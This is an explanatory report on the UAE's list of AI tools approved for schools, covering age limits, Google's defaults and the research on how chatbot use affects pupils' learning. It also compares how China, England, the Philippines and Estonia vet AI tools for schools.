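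The teacher can still lawfully use Claude to prepare handouts or to answer the class's questions on the board. Pupils may be able to use the model without a Claude account, because Anthropic has allowed other companies to build products for minors on its models if they add child safeguards. The school would have to approve the other company's product, which in a government school means a new application to the ministry. For most classes, it is simpler to give pupils Copilot or Gemini and have only the teacher use Claude.

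The ministry could clear this up by marking the adult-only tools on its list. It may have known about Manus's age limit, since the task it suggests for Manus, the weekly plan, is a teacher's job. But a parent can't tell from the list that the companies set different age limits.

### Google's decision to turn off AI by default

Google changed the default for school accounts twice in the second half of 2026. In August, it opened Gemini in Classroom, a chatbot inside its widely used homework platform, to pupils of all ages worldwide (Google, 2026). The feature reached only schools that had enabled Gemini, where it was on by default unless the school had already turned it off for pupils. Common Sense Media, citing American press reports, noted that several administrators learned of the change only after it happened.

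Pupils saw suggested prompts for their own class and assignment, with offers of guided help, study guides, practice quizzes and flashcards. In a UAE school that had enabled Gemini for all its pupils, a Grade 3 child could have found a chatbot next to her homework, four years before the ministry's rule would let her use one. The school had to notice the change and turn the feature off for the younger grades.

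On 3 November Google announced that it will change the default from on to off for Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search on schoolchildren's accounts. The tools will stay off until an administrator switches them on, according to *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (Kitson, 2026), a report by the AFP news agency. The change will apply worldwide, beginning in the United States. Google told AFP that it had not set a date, but *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) gives early 2027. UAE schools will probably have to wait longer than American ones, and they should check their own settings until then.

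The new default fits the ministry's approach, which keeps a tool out of the classroom until somebody approves it. The default covers only school accounts, so it does not affect a pupil's personal Google account on her phone.

Schools that ban AI would also lose Google Search. Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, said that Search and AI were "deeply integrated", and that pupils at these schools would see a message that Search was unavailable. Google presented this as giving schools more choice. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused the company of using monopoly power to force AI into public schools. McNeal argues more mildly that Google Search is so dominant that reluctant schools may accept the AI to keep it.

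Mamdani has a good case where younger children are concerned. A school can hardly have real control over AI if refusing it means pupils lose their usual way of looking things up. Google is also under pressure from two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who wrote to the company in October to ask why it had made AI features the default on school devices. They said more than 150 million students worldwide use Google Classroom.

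The link between Search and AI creates a problem under the UAE's age rule, which bars under-13s from generative AI. The summary that Google's AI writes above the search results is generative AI by any ordinary definition. A school must therefore either give ten-year-olds in Grade 5 something the ministry forbids or leave Search off and stop them from using Google to look things up. The ministry was probably thinking of chatbots when it wrote the rule, and it could make an exception for search summaries. Otherwise these classes will need a different search engine that lets the school turn off AI answers, or a teacher to do the searching.

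Grade 7 will be the most awkward year, because pupils reach the minimum age of 13 at different times. A school can apply different settings to different groups of accounts, so it could keep Gemini and Search off for the whole grade until June, or move each pupil to a group with access when they turn 13.

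## What studies show about the uses the guide suggests

A pupil who is old enough for ChatGPT and has permission to use it may still learn less with it than without it. In several experiments, people did better work while a chatbot was helping them, then did no better, or worse, when they had to work alone. In other experiments, people learned more with a chatbot. The results seem to depend largely on what they asked it to do.

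Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the evidence two weeks before the parents' guide came out. Their review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), found 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Most are randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the AI tool so that the groups are similar on average at the start. Trials in schools deserve more weight, because many of the newer trials tested university students, whose results are a poor basis for predicting effects on 13-year-olds.

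### Practice questions and explanations

One task the guide suggests is asking ChatGPT for ten mathematics questions with answers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a scientific journal in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of practice. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in Grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was very similar to one they had practised.

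The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had an ordinary chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a chatbot on the same model whose prompt included the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
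|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The chatbot scores are the average for books and notes plus the difference that the researchers estimated after allowing for pupils' earlier grades.)

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with books and notes, but 17% lower in the exam, a difference of 5.4 points out of 100. The hints prevented this loss but did not raise exam scores, even though practice scores more than doubled with them.

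Researchers usually give such effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. If a pupil in the middle of a group of 100 improves by 0.2 standard deviations, she overtakes about eight others. The exam loss in Turkey was about 0.2 standard deviations.

The message pupils most often sent to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils could therefore have done badly because they learned wrong methods, or because they relied on the chatbot instead of thinking through the problems themselves. The researchers favour the second explanation. They also found that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not believe they had learned less.

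GPT-4 is an old model, and current chatbots would solve nearly all of these problems. It is hard to know how this would change the result. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, estimates the exam loss at about 3.5 points for problems where GPT-4 made no errors, though this estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. A repeat of the experiment today might therefore find a smaller loss. It might also find a larger one, since a chatbot that is always right gives pupils even less reason to work through a problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined the results of many studies, found no significant difference in university students' learning between ChatGPT versions using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but both models are long out of date.

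Two trials with tools on the ministry's list had much better results. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4, in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The pupils were about 15, and Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that there were 759 of them. Pupils chosen by lottery could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school over six weeks in 2024. They worked in pairs, started with prompts from the teacher, and then asked Copilot their own questions while the teacher walked around the room.

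Pupils who won a place in the programme improved their English scores by 0.23 standard deviations more than applicants who did not. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the regular end-of-term exam, which covered the whole year's work. This is impressive for six weeks, but the programme offered up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, and those hours alone would probably have produced some of the gain. The pupils had also volunteered, so they may have been keener than most.

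Extra time is a less likely explanation in Sierra Leone, because teachers there used Gemini's Guided Learning setting in half of their ordinary mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Walker and colleagues report that, among 1,423 pupils in Grades 7 and 8, Guided Learning raised scores by 0.258 standard deviations compared with standard lessons. Here too, pupils worked in pairs, teachers set the objectives and classes held discussions. Google helped to run this trial of its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

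American schools have had smaller gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed roughly 2,500 pupils in Grades 6 to 8 at 18 Tennessee schools for two years. Some grades used Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions. The others had their usual remedial lessons, often with different software. The Khan Academy groups gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the website without the tutor.

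The pupils hardly used the tutor. In the second year, the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she had made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a related trial that gave nearly 7,000 pupils in the same district one practice program, with or without AI help. The help did not clearly improve results on a later test, but there were signs that it helped on one practised exercise when pupils had to master a skill before moving on. Most pupils in a study of an AI reading tutor also would not use it, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026).

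#### Asking for an explanation or an answer

Contractor and Reyes tested the kind of unrestricted use common at home, but with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the sessions allowed AI and provided ChatGPT (GPT-4o), while the others allowed only ordinary sources. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been able to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than those who had not. A week later, they scored 0.21 higher.

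Most of these students used ChatGPT to explain things, which may be why this result seems to contradict the Turkish one. Those who only had it do the work for them submitted much better essays, but they had lost the advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. That comparison is weak on its own because only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, were in this group, and they had chosen for themselves how to use it.

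Other experiments give it some support. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards using AI as a tutor, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. Later scores improved in four of the six. They also cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the loss from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils scored the same.

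Giving students the answer can work better than giving them hints, however. In a trial with 199 American college students, Walker and colleagues found that those who got the answer and an explanation from GPT-5 at once did better than those who first got encouragement and hints. The hints in Turkey came from teachers who knew the pupils' usual mistakes, and that may matter more than making pupils wait for the answer.

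It makes sense for a pupil to try each of the guide's ten questions herself before asking ChatGPT to explain the step where she went wrong. She should finish by answering a similar question without the chatbot, so that she finds out before the exam if she still can't do it.

A human teacher may still be the better choice. On 1 December 2026, Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* reported a study with that finding and its criticism of one AI tool's feedback. In an earlier British trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, those with an AI tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors, but an expert checked every message before the pupil saw it.

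### Feedback on essays

The guide suggests using Copilot to review geography essays. In the closest trial, 391 German pupils in Grades 10 and 11 wrote essays in English and got comments on their drafts from either teachers or GPT-4. Walker and colleagues report that the two groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their revisions or of the next piece they wrote. Pupils found immediate AI comments more useful and motivating, but did not spend longer revising because of them.

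An earlier trial compared GPT-3.5 feedback with no feedback among 459 German pupils in Grade 10. Pupils who received the feedback revised their essays more and felt more motivated. The largest study took place in Brazil before ChatGPT existed, with about 19,000 pupils in 178 public schools. Automated feedback improved essay scores over a school year, and adding human graders brought no further improvement. These results are good reasons to use AI comments when pupils would otherwise get only a mark, as often happens when a teacher has 120 essays to grade.

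Students can produce better drafts without becoming better writers. At an American university, teaching assistants who had AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback, and their students' revised essays scored higher, but the students did not do significantly better on a later test.

These trials tested comments, which leave the rewriting to the pupil. If Copilot rewrites her paragraph on why a port grew, she is closer to the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment whose advantage disappeared within a week. A teacher can check what she has learned by having her write a paragraph in class about a different port.

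Some evidence also covers pupils whom the UAE's age rule excludes. Two American studies followed a total of about 4,800 sixth graders. Some of them used Coursemojo, a reading and writing program in which AI asks questions and comments on answers. Coursemojo users scored higher on their state tests than pupils with standard lessons, by about 8 points in one study and 10.5 in the other. The researchers did not assign the program at random, so the schools that used it may have differed in other ways.

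### Summaries and study guides

The most relevant school trial on summaries is less encouraging. In England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by asking a GPT-3.5 chatbot about them, taking notes, or doing both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes estimate the benefit of adding notes to the chatbot at 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more, so their opinions are a poor way to judge a study tool.

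A tool that makes pupils work with the text may work better. In a trial with 58 American high school pupils, one group studied neuroscience with Learn Your Way, which adapts a textbook chapter and adds quizzes and feedback. That group scored higher than pupils who used a plain digital textbook, both immediately afterwards and three to seven days later. But the trial was small and could not separate the effect of the quizzes from that of the other features.

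The guide suggests having NotebookLM write a study guide with themes and discussion questions. On this evidence, a pupil should take her own notes before using the questions to test herself. If she only reads the study guide, she skips the part of the work that helped the English pupils.

### Lesson planning by teachers

Evidence that AI saves teachers time is fairly strong. In an English trial, 259 science teachers at 68 schools planned lessons for Years 7 and 8 over ten weeks. Those with ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent an average of 25 minutes a week less on planning, or 31% less time, than those who planned without AI. Reviewers found no loss of quality in the plans made with ChatGPT.

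A newer trial tested Aila, a lesson-planning tool from the publicly funded Oak National Academy, with 464 primary teachers in 108 English schools in autumn 2025. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, teachers with Aila spent two and a half hours a week on planning and resources, 49 minutes less than the comparison group, which could use other AI tools. The trial therefore measured the saving from Aila, not from AI in general. New teachers benefited most, while experienced ones often preferred to adapt plans they already had.

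In both trials, teachers used the tools less as the weeks went by. Fewer than one in five teachers in the Aila trial felt that the tool had meaningfully influenced their teaching.

Neither result shows whether the pupils learned as much. A spring 2025 trial in a Turkish chain of private schools did measure this. Some of the 193 teachers got a GPT-4o chatbot for planning, assessment and feedback, while the others worked as usual. Average exam scores did not change among their 2,816 pupils in Grades 5 to 12, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had previously had below-average results. The pupils of teachers with the chatbot also became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told the pupils about it.

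The teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce materials and changed little in them. Alp Sungu, who led the study and also worked on the Turkish mathematics experiment, told FutureEd that he thinks teachers were using AI to replace their own work rather than improve it. The trial did not test that explanation directly, but it is plausible, and a teacher who has barely read a worksheet is also unlikely to notice a mistake in it.

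This is relevant to the guide's suggestion that teachers use Manus to turn a curriculum into a weekly plan. Using Manus may save a teacher an hour, but she still has to decide which example her class will understand, and she could spend part of the hour on that.

### Attention, memory and creativity

Al Bayan reported the ministry's warning that excessive use of AI may weaken children's attention, memory and creativity. None of Walker and colleagues' summaries of the 52 studies mentions an effect on attention, so the ministry must have other grounds for that part of the warning.

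There is more evidence on memory:

| Participants | Use of AI | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 344 pupils in England | Studying texts with a chatbot | Understanding and remembering the texts | Worse than taking notes |
| 55 students and university staff | Writing essays with ChatGPT | Quoting from their own essay | 83% could not, against 11% of those who used a search engine or no tools |
| 85 undergraduates in Brazil | Preparing a presentation with ChatGPT | Surprise test 45 days later | Worse than without AI |
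| 211 undergraduates in the United States | Learning a subject with ChatGPT | Test one week later | Better than without AI |

All four studies measure how well people remembered particular material. None tests whether their memory in general got weaker, which is how a parent would probably understand the ministry's warning. If someone cannot quote an essay that ChatGPT wrote, it is because she never learned the wording, not because her memory is damaged. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a research review from Microsoft, which sells Copilot, similarly attributes poorer memory formation to overdependence and a lack of engagement.

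Another, simpler explanation for the Brazilian result may be that students with ChatGPT remembered less because they studied less. They spent 3.2 hours on their presentations, while the others spent 5.8.

None of these studies varied the amount of use over months, so they cannot show how much is excessive. Many other results cover only short-term performance. In Turkey, for example, the practice scores show what pupils could do with a chatbot open, and pupils took the exam at the end of the same session.

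The evidence on creativity is thin and mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite experiments in which people who wrote or brainstormed with AI produced a narrower range of ideas as a group. But in their own experiment, the essays of students with access to AI were no more alike than those of students without it. Similar stories across a class would be a problem, but they wouldn't show that each child had become less creative.

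Critical thinking has been easier to study, though the ministry's warning does not mention it. In Taiwan, 90 tenth graders did science-style inquiry tasks with ChatGPT's Study Mode, with comments from classmates, or with no special help. The ChatGPT group scored highest on argument and critical thinking. In Germany, 91 university students researched a scientific question with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users found the task easier but reasoned less well. Study Mode asks the user questions, which could explain the different results, although the ages, tasks and models also differed.

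On balance, the ministry is right to warn parents about heavy use, but its warning should have been narrower. The trials support telling a child that she will not remember work she lets a chatbot do, but not that using one every day will harm her memory.

### Tools and schools without trials

Schools do not need a special educational chatbot to get good results. The Nigerian pupils used the free version of Copilot with carefully prepared prompts. In a German trial with 241 pupils in Grades 7 to 9, adding motivational or study-strategy prompts to a GPT-4o chatbot did not improve learning compared with standard ChatGPT. But the best school results came from lessons where a teacher chose the task and watched the pupils work, so they are better evidence for the ministry's supervised classrooms than for 13-year-olds using Gemini alone.

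There is much less evidence on most of the twelve listed tools. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all appear in the trials described here. The summaries in Walker and colleagues' review do not mention the other nine: Canva, ImagineArt, Suno, Lovable, Perplexity, NotebookLM, Manus, Falcon and Claude. They also include no study in the UAE, none on learning Arabic and none of a music generator. The review draws mainly on one preprint server and leaves out the Nigerian trial, so it may have missed others.

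Results for English essays may not carry over to Arabic grammar, and there are no comparable results for Suno's periodic-table song. A chemistry teacher could play the song to one class, leave it out in another and give both the same quiz a week later. Two classes are too few to prove much, but she would learn whether the pupils who heard the song remember the chemistry.

Better evidence on Gemini and Copilot is coming. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announced trials in English secondary schools for spring and summer 2027. One will test Gemini's Guided Learning for Year 9 mathematics homework in up to 51 schools. Another, in Year 10 science, will compare revision using guided and standard modes of Copilot or Gemini with revision without AI, and pupils will take a test on their own one to two weeks later. The third will examine whether Year 9 pupils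 can judge when to leave a task to AI, and will test their recall after about three weeks. UAE schools will probably have to choose their tools for 2027-28 before the results are out.

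## How other education authorities choose AI tools for schools

China, England, the Philippines and Estonia have also had to decide which AI tools pupils may use, but none of them issued a short national list of ordinary chatbots, as the UAE's ministry did in February. China asks local education departments to keep lists. England publishes standards for products and lets schools choose. Schools in the Philippines assess and register the tools they use, and Estonia negotiates with AI companies for versions adapted to its pupils.

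| Authority | Whom the rules cover | Age limits | Who checks a tool | How a tool gets in or out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (2026) | Government schools; unclear for private ones | 13 and Grade 7 | The ministry | The ministry approves it; no known procedure for removal |
| China (May 2025) | Local education departments, schools, teachers, pupils and parents | By school stage, not by birthday | Local education departments | The department changes its list |
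| England (January 2025, updated January 2026) | Companies that supply schools | None in the standards, but filters must suit the user's age | The supplier, then the school | No list; the school starts or stops using it |
| Philippines (February 2026) | Public and private schools | Limits on direct use up to Grade 3 | The school or education office that wants it | An entry in a national registry, later marked "Retired" |
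| Estonia (from 2025) | Schools in the programme and the companies under contract | Upper secondary and vocational pupils | The foundation that runs the programme | By agreement with the company |

### China's limits by school stage

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) prohibits primary pupils from using "open-type" content generation independently. The guide does not define the term, which presumably refers to tools that write or draw whatever a child asks for. Teachers may use such tools as classroom aids. In middle school (Grades 7 to 9), pupils may explore the logic of generated content "to a moderate extent". In high school, they may use AI for exploratory learning, including learning how the technology works.

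China's primary-school ban covers only independent use, so a ten-year-old there could apparently type a question into a chatbot with her teacher beside her, which the UAE's age rule does not allow. On paper, a 14-year-old has less freedom in China, where students that age may analyse what a chatbot wrote, than in the UAE, where they may use one for coursework.

Under the guide, each education department is to set up a "dynamic whitelist" of generative AI tools that schools in its area may use, along with data security rules and ethical review. The guide names no products, sets no test that a tool must pass, and does not specify how often a department should revise its list. A chatbot could therefore be allowed in one city but not in the next. Schools must also have their own procedure for adopting AI, supervise its use, and adjust their rules as the technology changes.

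Some of the rules for teachers are stricter than the UAE's. A teacher may not use AI directly to answer pupils' questions. Read literally, this forbids typing a child's question into a chatbot and showing the class the answer, which UAE teachers can do for pupils who are too young for an account. But the same guide recommends virtual teaching assistants that interact with a class, so the rule is probably meant to stop teachers from handing over their job to the program.

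The Georgetown University centre that translated the guide describes it as best practice, and much of it lists things people "should" do. The title identifies it as the 2025 edition, so the ministry presumably expected to revise it.

### England's standards for products

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out the standards a tool should meet to be considered safe in schools and colleges. It is mainly written for the companies that sell these tools, which have to provide evidence that their products meet the standards even when the underlying model comes from another company. Schools can also use it to judge a product, but the department doesn't name a body that tests products or publish a list of those that pass.

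The first version, from January 2025, used the milder word "expectations". The department renamed them standards on 19 January 2026 and added four, according to Teachmate (2026), a company that sells AI tools to teachers. The new standards cover cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. More than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions in schools before the update, according to the slides *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

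It is less clear than the name suggests how binding the standards are. Olivia Bailey, a junior education minister, told Parliament in January that they set out safeguards that developers "must" meet, according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026). In April she called them expectations that products "should" meet, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026). Her April description is closer to the text of the standards, although some of them overlap with laws that do bind companies, such as data protection law.

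The older standards cover matters that any school would want to check:

- The filter must work throughout a long conversation, in several languages, on images, and on a pupil's own phone if she signs in with a school account.
- The product must log what pupils type and what it answers, and alert staff to harmful searches or to signs that a child is at risk.
- The company may not use personal data for commercial purposes, including training, without a lawful basis. It also needs permission to use a pupil's own writing, which for a child under 18 means a parent's permission.
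- The developer must test each new version or model before release.

The rule on new versions covers changes of model, which a list of product names does not.

The new standards cover chatbot behaviour in much more detail. By default, a chatbot should start with hints, ask pupils to attempt a first step, and show a complete solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also detect when pupils are leaving the thinking to the program, for instance by pasting text into an answer box, and report this to their teacher. It should avoid flattery and set time limits that pupils cannot override.

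The rule on hints is more specific than the research justifies, since the trials of hints in Turkey and the United States had mixed results. The department calls its standards a minimum that it may change as evidence arrives, and this rule is a good candidate for change.

Ordinary chatbots would probably fail several of the new standards. Under these standards, products should avoid phrases such as "I think" and names that suggest personhood. Claude has a person's name, and all four chatbots the UAE approved usually answer direct questions directly. A school version with the right settings might do better.

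English and Chinese guidance conflict on whether pupils should confide in AI about their feelings. The Chinese guide suggests that pupils, guided by teachers and parents, can tell an AI assistant about their anxiety and receive comfort. The English standards say that products should not invite such disclosures. If a product detects distress, it should direct the child to human help and, where appropriate, alert the school's safeguarding lead. The English approach is more cautious for a 14-year-old in real trouble because it brings in an adult.

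Companies have begun to declare that they comply with the DfE's standards. Teachmate published a table showing how it meets each one. Oak National Academy, which makes the lesson planner Aila, claims to exceed them in an article by Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*. Neither declaration is an independent test, and Teachmate's chief executive and technology chief had worked with the department on developing the standards.

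Suppliers and schools may also interpret the same standard differently. The department is working with the University of Oxford to collect practical examples of what the standards mean, through a *Call for Submissions*.

### The Philippines' registry and the "seven approved tools"

A report that the Philippines had approved seven AI tools for schools seems to be wrong. AI in Arabia's *Jordan Just Told Every Public School* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Grammarly, Quillbot, Canva, Tome and Khanmigo as approved under an order from the Philippine Department of Education (DepEd). The article also replaces "the Philippines" with "Jordan" in most of its text. *DepEd allows responsible AI use among learners, teachers nationwide* (2026), a news agency report in The Post, names the same seven as examples of applications that pupils may use and cite, in a list that ends with "among others".

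DepEd's order, *Foundational Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence in Basic Education* (2026), is dated 20 February. Its covering letter to heads of public and private schools directs "strict compliance", so it is more than advice. The department's instructions to schools describe a procedure for any tool, and their annexes contain a registry form but no list of seven products.

*Foundational Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Basic Education* (2026), a memo from the Philippine Department of Education's office in Imus City, near Manila, requires a school to carry out a privacy impact assessment before it uses an AI system. The assessment covers data privacy, security and child safety. The school must also assess whether its equipment and teachers are ready. It then records the system in a national AI Registry, which the department's Education Futures Office maintains.

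The department sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable**, and banned: for example, a chatbot that shames pupils into studying longer.
- **High**, with strict safeguards: software that watches pupils through a webcam during a test.
- **Limited**, with disclosure to users: an app that explains mathematics problems step by step.
- **Minimal**, with ordinary IT controls: a spelling checker.

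A chatbot's risk level can depend on what a school uses it for, which a list of product names cannot show. Asking it for practice questions is a limited risk, while using it to decide who gets a scholarship is a high one.

A registry entry records the tool's provider, purpose, risk level, responsible officer, date of last review and status ("Pilot", "Active" or "Retired"). An entry does not prove that the tool has passed any assessment. A tool can be listed before its privacy assessment has started, even though the school is supposed to finish that assessment before using the tool, and sample entries in the annex are still pending evaluation against the department's policy.

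The order restricts direct interaction with AI from kindergarten to Grade 3. Any such use requires supervision and safeguards, including telling parents, according to GMA News' *DepEd issues AI guidelines for basic education, bans facial recognition tools*. Education Secretary Sonny Angara described a graduated approach for older pupils, with more freedom for more independent learners. Pupils of any age must declare their use of AI. On the sample form, they list the tool, the part of the work it helped with, and the prompts.

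That form would settle much of the UAE's uncertainty about disclosure, though it could be longer than some of the homework.

The order is only months old, and its critics have mostly asked for more detail. Javier (2026), in *Contextualizing the K–12 Foundational Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence for Philippine Classrooms*, finds few practical examples to help teachers use AI in daily lessons. His criticism carries some weight because he works at the department. An opinion piece, *DepEd OKs classroom AI, now we must build the safety control* (2026), reports that the order requires vendors to submit safety test results, including rates of invented information, but objects that almost all the checks come before a school starts using a tool. It proposes that the registry should record failures in class, and that marking a tool "Retired" should cut off access to it across the public-school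 network.

### Estonia's agreements with OpenAI and Google

Estonia also chose products, but it negotiated over them first. Its programme, AI Leap, belongs to a foundation that the government set up with private partners in 2025. The state pays half the cost, according to Fintech Baltic. The programme was due to start with 20,000 pupils in Grades 10 and 11 in September 2025 and add vocational schools and the new Grade 10 pupils a year later, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*.

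The AI Leap programme announced in *For whom and when* that it would test Gemini and ChatGPT over the summer of 2025 and was negotiating with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. By October it had agreements with OpenAI and Google for adapted versions, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. Teachers had access by then, but most pupils did not yet have it. In June 2026, ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* cited a Wall Street Journal report that nearly 20,000 pupils were getting versions designed to guide them instead of giving direct answers.

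Negotiation gave Estonia some influence over the product. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that Estonia insisted on two conditions. The companies may not train their models on pupils' conversations, and the app must be able to recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the pupil to Estonian support services. The UAE's ministry may have asked for similar terms, but nothing in the reports on its list suggests that it did.

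Teachers don't always use the tools they are given. By March 2026, 71% of Estonian teachers in the programme had activated their premium accounts, up from 59% in December. This figure may overstate regular use, since it would include a teacher who signed in once and never returned.

The Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu has since examined the risks of the programme and its learning app, including data use, relationships in schools and dependence on technology partners. AI Leap publishes an overview of the main risks and recommendations from the analysis while the programme is still developing. This is useful because schools can see what might go wrong before they join.

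Vocational schools joined Estonia's programme in 2026-27, but Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reported in September that basic schools, which teach children up to about 16, were still waiting. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, said he knew younger pupils were already using AI on a massive scale. They do so without the protections that Estonia negotiated for older pupils.

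### A song generator for 14-year-olds

Suppose a chemistry teacher wants her class of 14-year-olds to make songs about the periodic table with a song generator such as Suno. She plans to do this in one lesson, three weeks from now.

In a UAE government school, the pupils are old enough, but the ministry's November list is probably advice for families and not an approval. So the teacher has to get Suno through the ministry's September review, which has no known deadline and may not finish before her lesson. A private school in Dubai can decide for itself and could do so in a few days. Either school would still have to check Suno's own terms for children.

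In China, she checks the local whitelist. If the generator is on it and her school has no objection, she could start almost at once. If it isn't listed, she has to wait for the education department, and the national guide sets no time limit. She also needs to revise her lesson plan, because the guide envisages middle school pupils, including 14-year-olds, analysing generated content, and they should not overuse AI in creative tasks. She could generate two verses herself and have the class find the chemical mistakes, which may well be the better lesson.

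The English teacher needs her school's agreement and evidence from the supplier. The school should ask whether the filter covers sung lyrics as well as typed ones, whether the product alerts staff if a pupil writes about self-harm, and whether the company trains its models on pupils' verses. If the supplier has published answers to each standard, the check might take a week or two. A consumer app that cannot send alerts to a school does not meet the standards. The rule against giving complete answers by default fits a mathematics problem better than a song, but if pupils are supposed to write the words themselves, a generator that writes them is the kind of product the department wants to discourage.

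In the Philippines, the school would probably class the generator as limited risk, since it interacts with pupils but isn't used to make important decisions about them. For the school's privacy assessment, staff rate the impact and probability of each risk from 1 to 4, then multiply the two ratings. If pupils might put a classmate's full name in an insulting song, the school could rate the impact at 3 and the probability at 2, giving a score of 6, which is a medium risk. If the teacher supplies the lyrics and operates the generator, the probability might fall to 1 and the score to 3, which is low.

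The school guesses the numbers, but the exercise shows the teacher which part of her plan to change. The school then registers the tool, and the pupils declare their prompts. The memo and annexes set no deadline. A school could do the assessment in a few days if the company's documents contain the information it needs, but would need weeks if it had to write to the company.

AI Leap does not help the Estonian teacher, because her pupils are in basic school and the programme's agreements are for ChatGPT and Gemini, not a music product. Her school would have to decide outside the programme. The first two national agreements took from early 2025 to the autumn, and if she waited for one covering a music product, her pupils might leave school before it was negotiated.

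The same lesson could therefore start tomorrow in one Chinese city but not at all in another. How soon it can start depends mostly on whether someone has already checked the tool, and the quality of those checks varies at least as much as the waiting time.

### Naming products or publishing standards

The case for naming products is that most schools can't test a chatbot. The English standards call for protection against users who try to trick the program into giving forbidden answers, and a primary school with 200 pupils has nobody who can judge that. A central team could do the testing once, so that the UAE's 1,180 or so schools wouldn't each have to repeat it. A teacher can also read four names in a few seconds, while a long standards document will mostly go unread.

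This is a good argument for a central check, but a list only saves schools work if the authority has checked the tools on it. The UAE ministry has not shown that it did, and most teachers could have named the first four tools without the list.

Lists also go out of date, and two of the UAE's twelve entries were outdated before the guide appeared. China's answer is to keep the list "dynamic", but this does not help much unless each department has people to maintain it.

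Standards work better than lists when products change, because they apply to next year's products as well as this year's. They also apply equally to all companies. A ministry that names Gemini gives Google an advantage over a small Emirati firm with a safer product, and pupils who learn on one chatbot may keep using it as adults. Under a standard, the small firm can compete by meeting the requirements. A standard can also lead companies to change what they build, whereas a ministry drawing up a list can only choose from what they already sell.

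One objection is that if no one checks whether products meet a standard, schools have to rely on the seller's word. A company has an incentive to interpret "effectively and reliably" loosely when it describes its own filter. Standards can also favor large companies, which can more easily pay for the monitoring, expert oversight and testing that England expects. Small firms might do better if the government ran the tests and charged them little.

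Estonia's method relies on a contract, which can be enforced, at least in principle, but it favours particular companies more openly than any list does. Estonia obtained adapted products with a population of about 1.3 million. The UAE has roughly that many school pupils alone, so it would be in a strong position to bargain. OpenAI called Estonia an example for the world, and companies will often make concessions to gain a customer they can cite in that way.

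None of these methods controls what pupils do at home. Huesca (2026), in *Are our schools ready for AI?*, points out that the Philippine registry cannot detect a consumer chatbot on a child's own phone. Standards for school products have the same gap. A list of named tools is more useful at home, because parents choosing an app will not conduct a privacy impact assessment. But they do need to know the age limit, which account to open and what to switch off. The UAE list, which gives twelve names and a sample task for each, does not include this information.

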